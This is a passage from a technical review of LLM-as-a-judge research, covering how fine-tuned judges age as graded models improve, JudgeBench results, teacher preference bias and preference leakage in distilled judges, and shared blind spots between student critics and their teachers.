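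The method halves the GPT-4 bill with a small loss of accuracy, but it doesn't catch the student's confident errors. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was still wrong on about a fifth of the items where it was most confident. The researchers didn't test CascadedEval on LLMBar, where a student that favors polished answers could be both confident and wrong. Users also have to send half of their texts to an outside provider, which rules the method out for anyone who chose an open judge for privacy.

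## Judging newer models and harder answers

A student judge stays as it was at the end of its training, while the models it grades keep improving. Users can avoid the format failures that Huang and colleagues found by sticking to the judge's training format, but they can't stop the answers from changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect on Olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. If $A_e(J_t)$ is the accuracy on answers of kind $e$ of a judge trained on answers of kind $t$, their three tests are:

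- Future-proofing, $A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$, is the change when a judge trained on older models' answers has to grade newer models' answers.
- Backward compatibility, $A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$, compares a judge trained on newer answers with one trained on older answers when both grade older answers.
- Question generalisation is the difference between accuracy on questions that were not in the training data and accuracy on fresh answers to questions that were.

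"Old" and "new" here mean weak and strong. The weak models solved about 25% of the problems per attempt and the strong ones about 45%, and some models were in the strong group because they were larger, not more recent.

### How the students learned

Each pair consisted of a right and a wrong answer from the same model. GPT-4o, the teacher, judged each pair several times, and Singh and colleagues kept only the pairs it sometimes judged correctly and sometimes incorrectly. This gave about 70,000 training examples. Because the known answers showed which of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct, the student models did not have to copy its mistakes.

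Singh and colleagues trained three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's correct judgments. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the incorrect ones. For a correct judgment $y^+$ and an incorrect judgment $y^-$ of the same pair $x$, DPO minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

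where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the correct judgment becomes more likely relative to the incorrect one. The third method added the two losses together.

A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The table shows changes in percentage points. The last two columns compare a judge trained from scratch on newer answers with one trained on older answers.

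| Starting model and training | Older to newer answers | Seen to unseen questions | Retraining, effect on newer answers | Retraining, effect on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | −3.0 | −1.7 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | −4.2 | −2.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| DPO | −5.5 | −4.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Both | −3.2 | −4.9 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, untrained | −4.7 | −0.1 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | −4.0 | −2.1 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
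| DPO | −1.6 | −4.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Both | −3.5 | −4.7 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B, untrained | −2.7 | −0.3 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | −0.9 | −4.7 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| DPO | −3.2 | −8.0 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Both | −6.2 | −5.5 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

GPT-4o's mistakes were useful for training. On older answers to unseen questions, students trained only on correct judgments scored 46–47%, while those trained with both losses scored 57–71%.

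### Newer answers and unseen questions

Every trained judge did worse on newer answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce future-proof judges. But the average drop was 3.5 points before training and 3.6 after it, so training on older answers barely widened the gap. The newer answers were harder to judge, likely because each pair of answers comes from a problem that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and for a stronger model those tend to be harder problems.

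The drop on unseen questions is different because it barely affects the untrained models, which lost 0.7 points on average, while the trained judges in the table lost 4.6. Among judges trained and tested on newer answers, the largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral 24B trained with both loss functions. The trained judges had probably memorised some of the correct results during training and could use them as reference answers when judging other attempts at the same problems.

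Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two Mistral AI models on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions that depend more on knowledge. The drop on newer answers was only 0.1 to 1.8 points, so how long a judge stays useful also depends on the subject.

### Retraining and continued training

Retraining from scratch on newer answers helped in all nine cases. On the maths problems, it raised accuracy on newer answers by 4.1 points on average and lowered it on older answers by 1.1. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy on newer answers by 1.3 to 4.4 points, with almost no loss on older ones. A group that can retrain its judge therefore has little reason to keep the old one, except to keep its scores comparable over time.

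A cheaper option is to take the old judge and train it a little longer on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, for one pass through the data instead of three. These are the results on newer answers to unseen questions:

| Starting model | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | New judge, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
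| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues write that continued training largely removes the advantage of starting from scratch. Their accuracy figures contradict this, since the updated judges are still about 4 points behind judges trained from scratch. The near-zero values they cite for the two Mistral AI models are the updated judges' gains over the old judges, so the update barely helped.

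The update changed accuracy on older answers by +0.7, −1.1 and −1.7 points, which was no better overall than retraining. These runs used a $\beta$ of 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, which let the updated judge differ more from the original judge, Mistral 24B's accuracy on newer answers fell to 62.4%, lower than before the update. A longer run might have done better.

### JudgeBench

Singh and colleagues built their pairs using a method similar to that of *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a general test of judges. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with checkable answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They paired a right answer with a wrong one and removed answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and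 42 on code.

Since the same model wrote both answers, they look alike, and preferring the more polished one doesn't help a judge much. One question asks for the capacity of a noisy channel whose output power is 2, including a noise power of 1. The right answer subtracts the noise to get a signal power of 1, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 1), or 0.5 bits. The wrong answer treats the whole output as signal and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2), or about 0.79 bits. Both use the correct formula and explain their steps, so the judge has to notice the error in the signal power.

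A judge saw each pair in both orders. It got credit if it was right both times, or right once and undecided once.

| Judge | Score | Pairs with contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 50.9% | – |
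| GPT-4o, solving the problem first | 56.6% | – |

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, not the older OpenAI models that had taught these students. They describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its guess when the answers are swapped. A judge that guesses separately for each order would score 25%, the same as JudgeLM 7B.

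Much of the students' trouble came from inconsistent verdicts. When Auto-J's verdicts were consistent, they were right about 65% of the time, so it could detect some errors. Input length was another problem. PandaLM and JudgeLM could process only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. PandaLM also declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

The test was also harder for GPT-4o than for other models, because it had to reject wrong answers it had generated itself. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own.

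### Scores in 2026

GPT-4o's result is now out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models in March and April 2026, and the best two scored about 96% on JudgeBench. In September, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported scores around 90% for two open models small enough to run on a single data-centre processor. *JudgePanel* (2026) includes results for judges with specialised training.

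| Judge | JudgeBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | Norman and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.9% | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | Cao and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | Norman and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | Norman and colleagues |
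| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (specialised judge) | 56.5% | *JudgePanel* |

The scores aren't strictly comparable. Norman and colleagues took one judgment per pair and left out ties. This is more lenient than the original rule and gave GPT-4o 10 points more. It particularly favours judges with a strong position bias, such as Qwen 3 8B, which chose the same position in 69% of its verdicts on MT-bench. Cao and colleagues used only a quarter of the pairs, so their figures could easily be off by several points.

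Even so, the gap between closed and open models is now small compared with the gap between general models and specialised judges. Qwen 3.6 27B scores within about 6 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek-GRM, also 27B, scores about 34 points below Qwen. DeepSeek-GRM came out in 2025, so much of its deficit probably comes from its older starting model rather than its training as a judge. *JudgePanel* finds no consistent advantage for specialised judges over general models, even at 70 billion parameters. For correctness on hard problems, someone choosing an open judge today should try a recent general-purpose model first.

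A test based on human preferences would not have shown these differences. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.1% on MT-bench, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9%, but was 30 points behind it on JudgeBench.

### Solving the problem and judging it

Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, especially when the judge knows that one of two answers is right. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models both solve the JudgeBench problems and judge the pairs of answers.

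| Model | All: solves | All: judges | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Code: solves | Code: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The published table swaps Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning, as the number of questions in each group shows. They are corrected here.)

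Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved. Four models are limited evidence, and the result doesn't show that a judge fails on the same problems it can't solve. Results also varied a lot by subject. All four models judged maths better than they solved it, but they were much worse at judging code than at writing it. A model can write a working program in its own way and still miss a bug in someone else's.

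A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, ahead of GPT-4o, while the same Llama model scored only 40.9% when prompted as a judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can learn to check a stronger one's work. Part of the gain, however, comes from the reward model scoring each answer separately, which rules out contradictory verdicts on the same pair.

The shelf-life experiment allows a rough comparison between two causes of failure, unfamiliar answers and a judge too weak to solve the problem. Retraining on newer answers added about 4 points, and some of that gain may come from practice on harder problems rather than familiarity with a new style. The starting model mattered more. On newer answers, the Mistral 24B judge trained on older answers beat both retrained 8-billion-parameter judges with every training method. When trained with both losses, it scored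 65.2%, while they scored 59.3% and 60.9%.

Models also already tend to agree when judging style. Cao and colleagues had 21 models compare answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons (excluding two judges with severe position bias). They agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct.

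Fresh training data can familiarize a judge with a new style, but a judge that can't solve the problem needs a stronger starting model or a reference answer, and neither is a complete fix. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges' scores fell as the tasks got harder, and they fell 1.5 times as fast without the correct answer. On the hardest tasks, all six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to the largest commercial ones, scored between 77% and 82% without the correct answer. Seeing the correct answer slightly lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because they relied on it too rigidly and marked down other valid solutions.

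## Whether a student judge favours its teacher's answers

Student judges often have to grade their teacher's answers. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus learned to judge from GPT-4, which also wrote some of the answers that judges compare in MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. A student that had learned to prefer GPT-4's writing would rank GPT-4, and any model that writes like it, too high.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define teacher preference bias by comparing two probabilities. Take pairs in which the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model wrote the other. If $y_s$ is the answer the student picks, $y_{gt}$ the answer that is really better and $y_{tg}$ the teacher's answer, the student is biased when

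$$P(y_s = y_{tg}) \gg P(y_{gt} = y_{tg})$$

Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A student judge that picks GPT-4's answer 62 times is close to fair, even if it makes many mistakes, because the mistakes roughly cancel. A student that picks it 80 times gives GPT-4 about 20 too many wins.

This definition doesn't specify what causes the preference. A judge that favours long answers could meet it, because GPT-4 tends to write long answers, and so could a judge that never trained on GPT-4's feedback. To show that training on the teacher's feedback causes the preference, an experiment has to change the teacher and keep everything else the same.

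Liu and colleagues trace the bias to the teacher's self-preference, which the student copies. Recent evidence supports both parts of this explanation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers, and each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even judges whose answers ranked near the bottom did this. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that students picked up their teachers' leanings towards the opinions of particular demographic groups, although the training data contained ordinary tasks and no opinion questions.

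### One starting model, two teachers

Liu and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B on the same pairs of answers, with feedback and verdicts from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did this with Auto-J's comparisons and with 2,000 items from Prometheus 2's Preference Collection. They then repeated the training on only the items where both teachers gave the same verdict, so only the written feedback differed.

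Liu and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy against human preferences from MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. To measure bias, they used pairs from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), each containing a good answer and an attractive bad one. GPT-4 wrote the bad answer in every pair they used, so a judge that overrates GPT-4 should score low.

| Training data | Teacher | MT-bench | Chatbot Arena | OffsetBias |
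|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all items | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Auto-J, all items | GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Auto-J, same verdict | GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Auto-J, same verdict | GPT-4 | 72.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection, all items | GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 53.8% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection, all items | GPT-4 | 73.4% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection, same verdict | GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | 53.3% | 32.0% |
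| Preference Collection, same verdict | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |

The student taught by GPT-4 agreed better with people on ordinary pairs in all eight comparisons, though some of the leads are tiny. The half-point lead on MT-bench, with at most 1,000 test pairs, could easily be chance. On OffsetBias, where GPT-4 wrote the bad answers, the same student did worse every time, by 5.0 to 8.7 points.

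The gap on OffsetBias persists when the two teachers' verdicts are identical, which suggests that written feedback alone can pass on the bias. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts contribute too, because the gap is smaller when the verdicts match. On Auto-J's data, the gap did shrink from 8.7 to 5.0 points, but only because the student taught by GPT-3.5 got worse, while the one taught by GPT-4 hardly changed. On the Preference Collection, the gap grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

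This data was also unlikely to contain many biased verdicts. In Auto-J's set, GPT-4's verdicts had been filtered using human labels. In the Preference Collection, GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair, so no verdict could favour GPT-4 over another model.

An example from Auto-J's training data suggests how learning from a teacher's feedback might lead a student judge to favour the teacher's answers. Two answers fact-check a claim about which creatures would dominate the Earth after humans. One quotes the claim twice, calling it "Not quite correct" and then "Could not tell". GPT-4 preferred this answer without noting the contradiction in its feedback. It praised the answer's depth and its citation of climate change, although the answer cites no source. A student that learns to write such feedback learns to look for detail and apparent knowledge, which are common in GPT-4's own answers.

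A student judge may also favour its teacher's answers because they are familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges from four open model families. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, although no model judged its own answers. Same-family text was about twice as predictable per token to the judges, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They treat this as an association because they did not vary predictability on its own. If predictability does cause the preference, training a student to write thousands of GPT-4's critiques could lead it to favour GPT-4's prose by making that prose more predictable to it, whatever verdicts the critiques gave.

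### A taste for GPT-4 or for polish

Both students score far below 50% on OffsetBias, so something other than the choice of teacher must be pulling them towards the bad answers. Mistral 7B scored only 32.2% before any training as a judge. With Auto-J's data, the 31.8-point distance between 50% and the student taught by GPT-4 breaks down as follows:

| Stage | OffsetBias score | Points lost at this stage |
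|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | – |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 32.2% | 17.8 |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| Taught by GPT-4 instead | 18.2% | 8.7 |

More than half of the shortfall was there from the start, and only the last 8.7 points, a little over a quarter of the total, depend on using GPT-4 as the teacher.

Much of that starting weakness comes from how Park and colleagues built OffsetBias, a training set meant to teach judges to resist attractive wrong answers. For about a third of its 8,504 pairs, they adapted LLMBar's GPTInst method, pairing an answer to the user's instruction, taken from GPT-3.5 or the source data set, with GPT-4's answer to a similar instruction. For the rest, they prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to write an answer that looks correct but contains a deliberate fault. The example in the prompt describes the kookaburra accurately except that it places the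 bird in Korea. Park and colleagues then dropped every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a Llama-based judge got right. As in LLMBar, this filter can push a judge's accuracy below 50% even if the judge doesn't favour GPT-4's answers.

GPT-3.5 helped build the set, which complicates the comparison between teachers in two opposite ways. The filter kept pairs that GPT-3.5 misjudged, which should hurt a student that copies GPT-3.5's judgments. But GPT-3.5 also wrote some of the better answers, which should help a student that favours its teacher's answers. The 8.7 points may therefore partly reflect a preference for GPT-3.5.

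Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a user asks for two topics for a persuasive essay. The answer labelled better names gun control and plant-based diets. The other offers two classroom debates, on technology in schools and on limiting poor countries' industrial growth, with arguments on both sides. The student chose the debates for their vividness and depth. Liu and colleagues present this as a failure, but the debate questions would make good essay topics.

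Park and colleagues had already suspected that judges prefer GPT-4's answers. They attributed this to the judges' training sets, in which GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers, and these tend to be longer than the rejected ones. This could help explain why both of Liu's students do badly, but not why one does worse than the other, because both trained on the same answers.

EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs by Park and colleagues, allows the before-and-after comparison that Huang and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned judges lacked. Mixtral scored 33.7% on it, and Prometheus 2 8x7B, which started from Mixtral, scored 33.8%, so training on GPT-4's judgments did not make the model easier to fool overall. On the pairs that test for length bias, however, its score fell from 35.3% to 14.7%. There are only 17 such pairs, but the drop fits the idea that students learn to favour the fullness of GPT-4's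 answers.

Research on self-preference has had the same difficulty separating a preference for one author from poor judgment. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer, occurred mainly when the judge was bad at the task itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that such a judge might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore compared each judge's vote for its own inferior answer with its vote for another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior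 answers. About half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance under this control.

OffsetBias could support a similar control. Claude 3 Opus wrote 1,044 of its deceptive answers, under the same instructions as GPT-4, but Liu and colleagues left these out. If the student taught by GPT-4 were fooled by Claude's answers as often as by GPT-4's, the cause would be the answers' polish. If GPT-4's answers fooled it more often, and by a wider margin than they did the student taught by GPT-3.5, the case for teacher preference bias would be much stronger.

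They applied their definition to ordinary answers by comparing how often the student taught by GPT-4 and human raters preferred GPT-4's answers in MT-bench. This test is more realistic because the answers were not written to deceive. But comparing the student only with people can't separate a preference for GPT-4 from a preference for long, detailed text. On balance, the experiments suggest that the teacher probably has a real effect, of perhaps 5 to 9 points on a test designed to bring it out, in addition to the student's larger, existing bias towards polished answers.

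### AGDe-Judge

Liu and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy called AGDe-Judge, which adds a cheaper assistant model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen2.5 7B. They assume that the assistant doesn't share GPT-4's bias toward GPT-4 answers.

The first stage removes doubtful verdicts. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4, and 1,000 pairs on which the two agree serve to train an auxiliary model by DPO on the answers themselves. Each pair then gets a reward margin:

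$$t = \ln\frac{M(r^+\mid q)}{M_0(r^+\mid q)} - \ln\frac{M(r^-\mid q)}{M_0(r^-\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r^+$ is the answer the teacher preferred, $r^-$ is the other answer, and $M_0$ and $M$ are the auxiliary model before and after training. Suppose training made the preferred answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The margin is ln 20 + ln 10, or about 5.3, which is above the threshold of 5, so the pair stays in the data. If both answers had become 20 times as likely, the margin would be 0 and the pair would be removed. A negative margin means training shifted the auxiliary model towards the answer the teacher rejected.

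In the second stage, the assistant lists serious flaws in both answers without choosing a winner. It then writes a new evaluation based on that list and GPT-4's feedback. The third stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the new text.

The table compares AGDe-Judge with simpler alternatives, all trained from Mistral 7B on Auto-J's pairs. Merging works much as it does in Prometheus 2. The middle column shows average accuracy on six standard tests.

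| Source of training feedback | Six standard tests | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, merged | 76.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, merged | 76.8% | 34.0% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 | 77.1% | 39.1% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 37.3% |

AGDe-Judge more than doubled the OffsetBias score of the student taught by GPT-4, and its ordinary accuracy rose as well. But it still picked the bad answer in about six of ten pairs and scored only 5 to 7 points higher than untrained Mistral. A student taught only by Qwen2.5 7B got almost the same OffsetBias score as the AGDe-Judge version with Qwen as assistant. A merge of two judges, one taught by GPT-4 and one by Qwen, came within half a point of AGDe-Judge on the standard tests without any of the filtering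 or rewriting.

With GPT-3.5 as assistant, filtering verdicts alone raised the OffsetBias score to 27.4%, and rewriting the feedback alone raised it to 33.5%. Again, the written feedback seems to matter more than the verdicts. Part of the improvement comes from changing the teacher, since the assistant writes the text that the student learns from. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own evaluation after reading GPT-4's, without the list of flaws, the score was 32.0%.

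The threshold is a reason for caution because the headline result uses the one that did best on the same test, and other thresholds did much worse. The OffsetBias score was 39.1% at a threshold of 5, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10, both lower than with no filter. Liu and colleagues explain that a low threshold leaves too many bad verdicts and a high one too few examples. That would explain a peak in the middle, but not why a mild filter does worse than none. Either the scores vary a lot between training runs or the method needs careful tuning.

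### Preference leakage

In the reverse case, a model judges answers from a student that learned from it or from one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named and measured this bias. (They are a different team from Auto-J's.) Their students write ordinary answers, not critiques, but the problem matters for open judges too, because many of the models they grade learned from GPT-4's text. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relatedness between the model that generates the training data and the judge:

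- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They used versions of these student models without instruction training, so that earlier distillation would not affect the results. The teachers then compared the students' answers on two public prompt sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

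Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave 55.1% of the wins to its own Mistral student and 44.9% to Gemini's student. Gemini gave 63.2% to its own student and 36.8% to GPT-4o's. Averaged across the two judges, GPT-4o's student won 45.95% and Gemini's won 54.05%. Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above that student's average. The score is the mean of these two margins, each divided by the student's average: (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05)/2, or 18.4%.

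When a test has no ties, the formula simplifies. If $d$ is the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student and $a$ is their average, then

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{d}{4a(1-a)}$$

In the example, $d$ is 0.183 and $a$ is 0.4595, which again gives 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is roughly the number of percentage points by which the judges disagree, each favouring its own student. The same disagreement gives a higher score when the match is lopsided, about 29% if the average win rate is 20%.

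| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All the large scores in this table involve Gemini, although Li and colleagues call the bias widespread. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its pairings with GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 10% to 15%, while its pairing with Llama stayed near zero. The scores also vary with the wording of the judging prompt. Rewriting it raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

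Both judges can be biased even when the score is near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama write in similar styles, for example, each may overrate both students equally. A high score also doesn't show which judge is biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the students on 100 questions, and found that Gemini was the most biased towards its own student and Llama the least.

The bias weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. These are averages over both tests for Mistral students whose training data goes back to GPT-4o or Gemini:

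| Relationship between data generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new instructions | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student, so the judge's style remained almost intact after a second round of copying. The low score for different series is harder to interpret because the judges there, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models, and noisier verdicts would shrink any difference between judges. Li and colleagues did not test a judge that had learned from the data generator, as when Prometheus or Auto-J grades a model trained on GPT-4's answers.

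Training students on the teachers' text spread the bias far more than training them on the teachers' verdicts. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' answers had an average score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% when the teachers only chose between the student's own answers and DPO trained it on those choices. Feedback text also had more effect than labels on student judges. In both settings, the bias seems to spread mainly through the teacher's prose.

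A judge can favour its own student's answers without recognising them. When shown one answer from each of two students, GPT-4o identified its own student's 52.0% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The answers do differ in detectable ways, since a small text classifier told the three teachers' students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic patterns while keeping the content. This lowered the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting patterns instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score by only about 4 points, from 18.8%.

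In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the five judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The criterion was strict, since a preference for the data source had to appear for both small models, and there were only 200 test scenarios. The judges also scored each answer separately on simple scales, which may leave less room for a judge's preferences than choosing between two answers.

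Warning a judge against self-preference did not reduce its bias. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge erred in favour of GPT-4's students, such as Vicuna, than against them. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Correcting each verdict for the bias measured on similar human-labelled examples lowered it to 7.3, but that requires human labels for the kind of answer being judged.

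A user who knows how the graded model was trained can avoid the need for correction by choosing an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. This rule prevents a GPT model from grading another GPT model, but it would still let GPT-4o grade a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Li and colleagues found some of their highest scores in that case.

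## Whether a student critic misses the same flaws as its teacher

A preference for the teacher's answers is a bias, meaning a skew in a judge's verdicts. A critic can also have a blind spot, a kind of flaw that it never reports. Suppose a critic scores long answers too generously and never flags an answer that gives a drug dose in milligrams instead of micrograms. Researchers can measure the length bias by padding answers and checking how much the scores rise, and can then correct for it. The blind spot leaves nothing in the critic's output to correct, and finding it requires testing the critic on answers with known dosage errors.

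A shared miss is a flaw that both teacher and student fail to report. An evaluator can measure how strongly misses are shared by comparing the student's miss rate on flaws the teacher missed with its rate on flaws the teacher caught. The two rates are equal if the student and teacher err independently.

Take 100 flawed answers, of which the teacher misses 20 and the student 30. Independent misses would overlap on 30% of 20, or 6. Suppose they overlap on 18:

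| Flaws | Student misses, if independent | Student misses, if 18 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that the teacher missed | 6 (30%) | 18 (90%) |
| 80 that the teacher caught | 24 (30%) | 12 (15%) |

The student catches 70 of the 100 flaws in both cases, so its accuracy is the same. But of the 20 flawed answers that the teacher passed, it catches 14 in the first case and only 2 in the second.

A student and teacher with matching error rates may still miss different flaws. In *CHSM8* (2026), a chess project, a small student had almost the same share of contradicted labels as its teacher, 4.5% against 4.7%, but they could have mislabelled different games. The project also reports a more useful measure, which takes the student's agreement with the teacher on the same game, subtracts their agreement on different games, and divides by the same quantity for two samples from the teacher. The result was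 94%. A test of shared misses needs a similar comparison with the teacher's agreement with itself, because a teacher that misses a flaw once may catch it on a second try.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a distilled critic and its own teacher miss the same flaws. The available evidence is indirect because it concerns other kinds of model, judges with no known teacher, biases, or errors that researchers planted.

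### Flaws that everyone misses

Some flaws are hard for any critic to find, so two critics can miss the same ones without either having learned from the other. Suppose 20 of the 100 flaws are hard and 80 are easy. The teacher misses 16 hard flaws and 4 easy ones, and the student misses 18 hard flaws and 12 easy ones. If their misses are independent within each group, they will both miss 14.4 hard flaws and 0.6 easy ones on average, for a total of 15. The simple calculation predicts only 6 shared misses, so difficulty alone explains 9 of the 12 shared misses beyond those 6.

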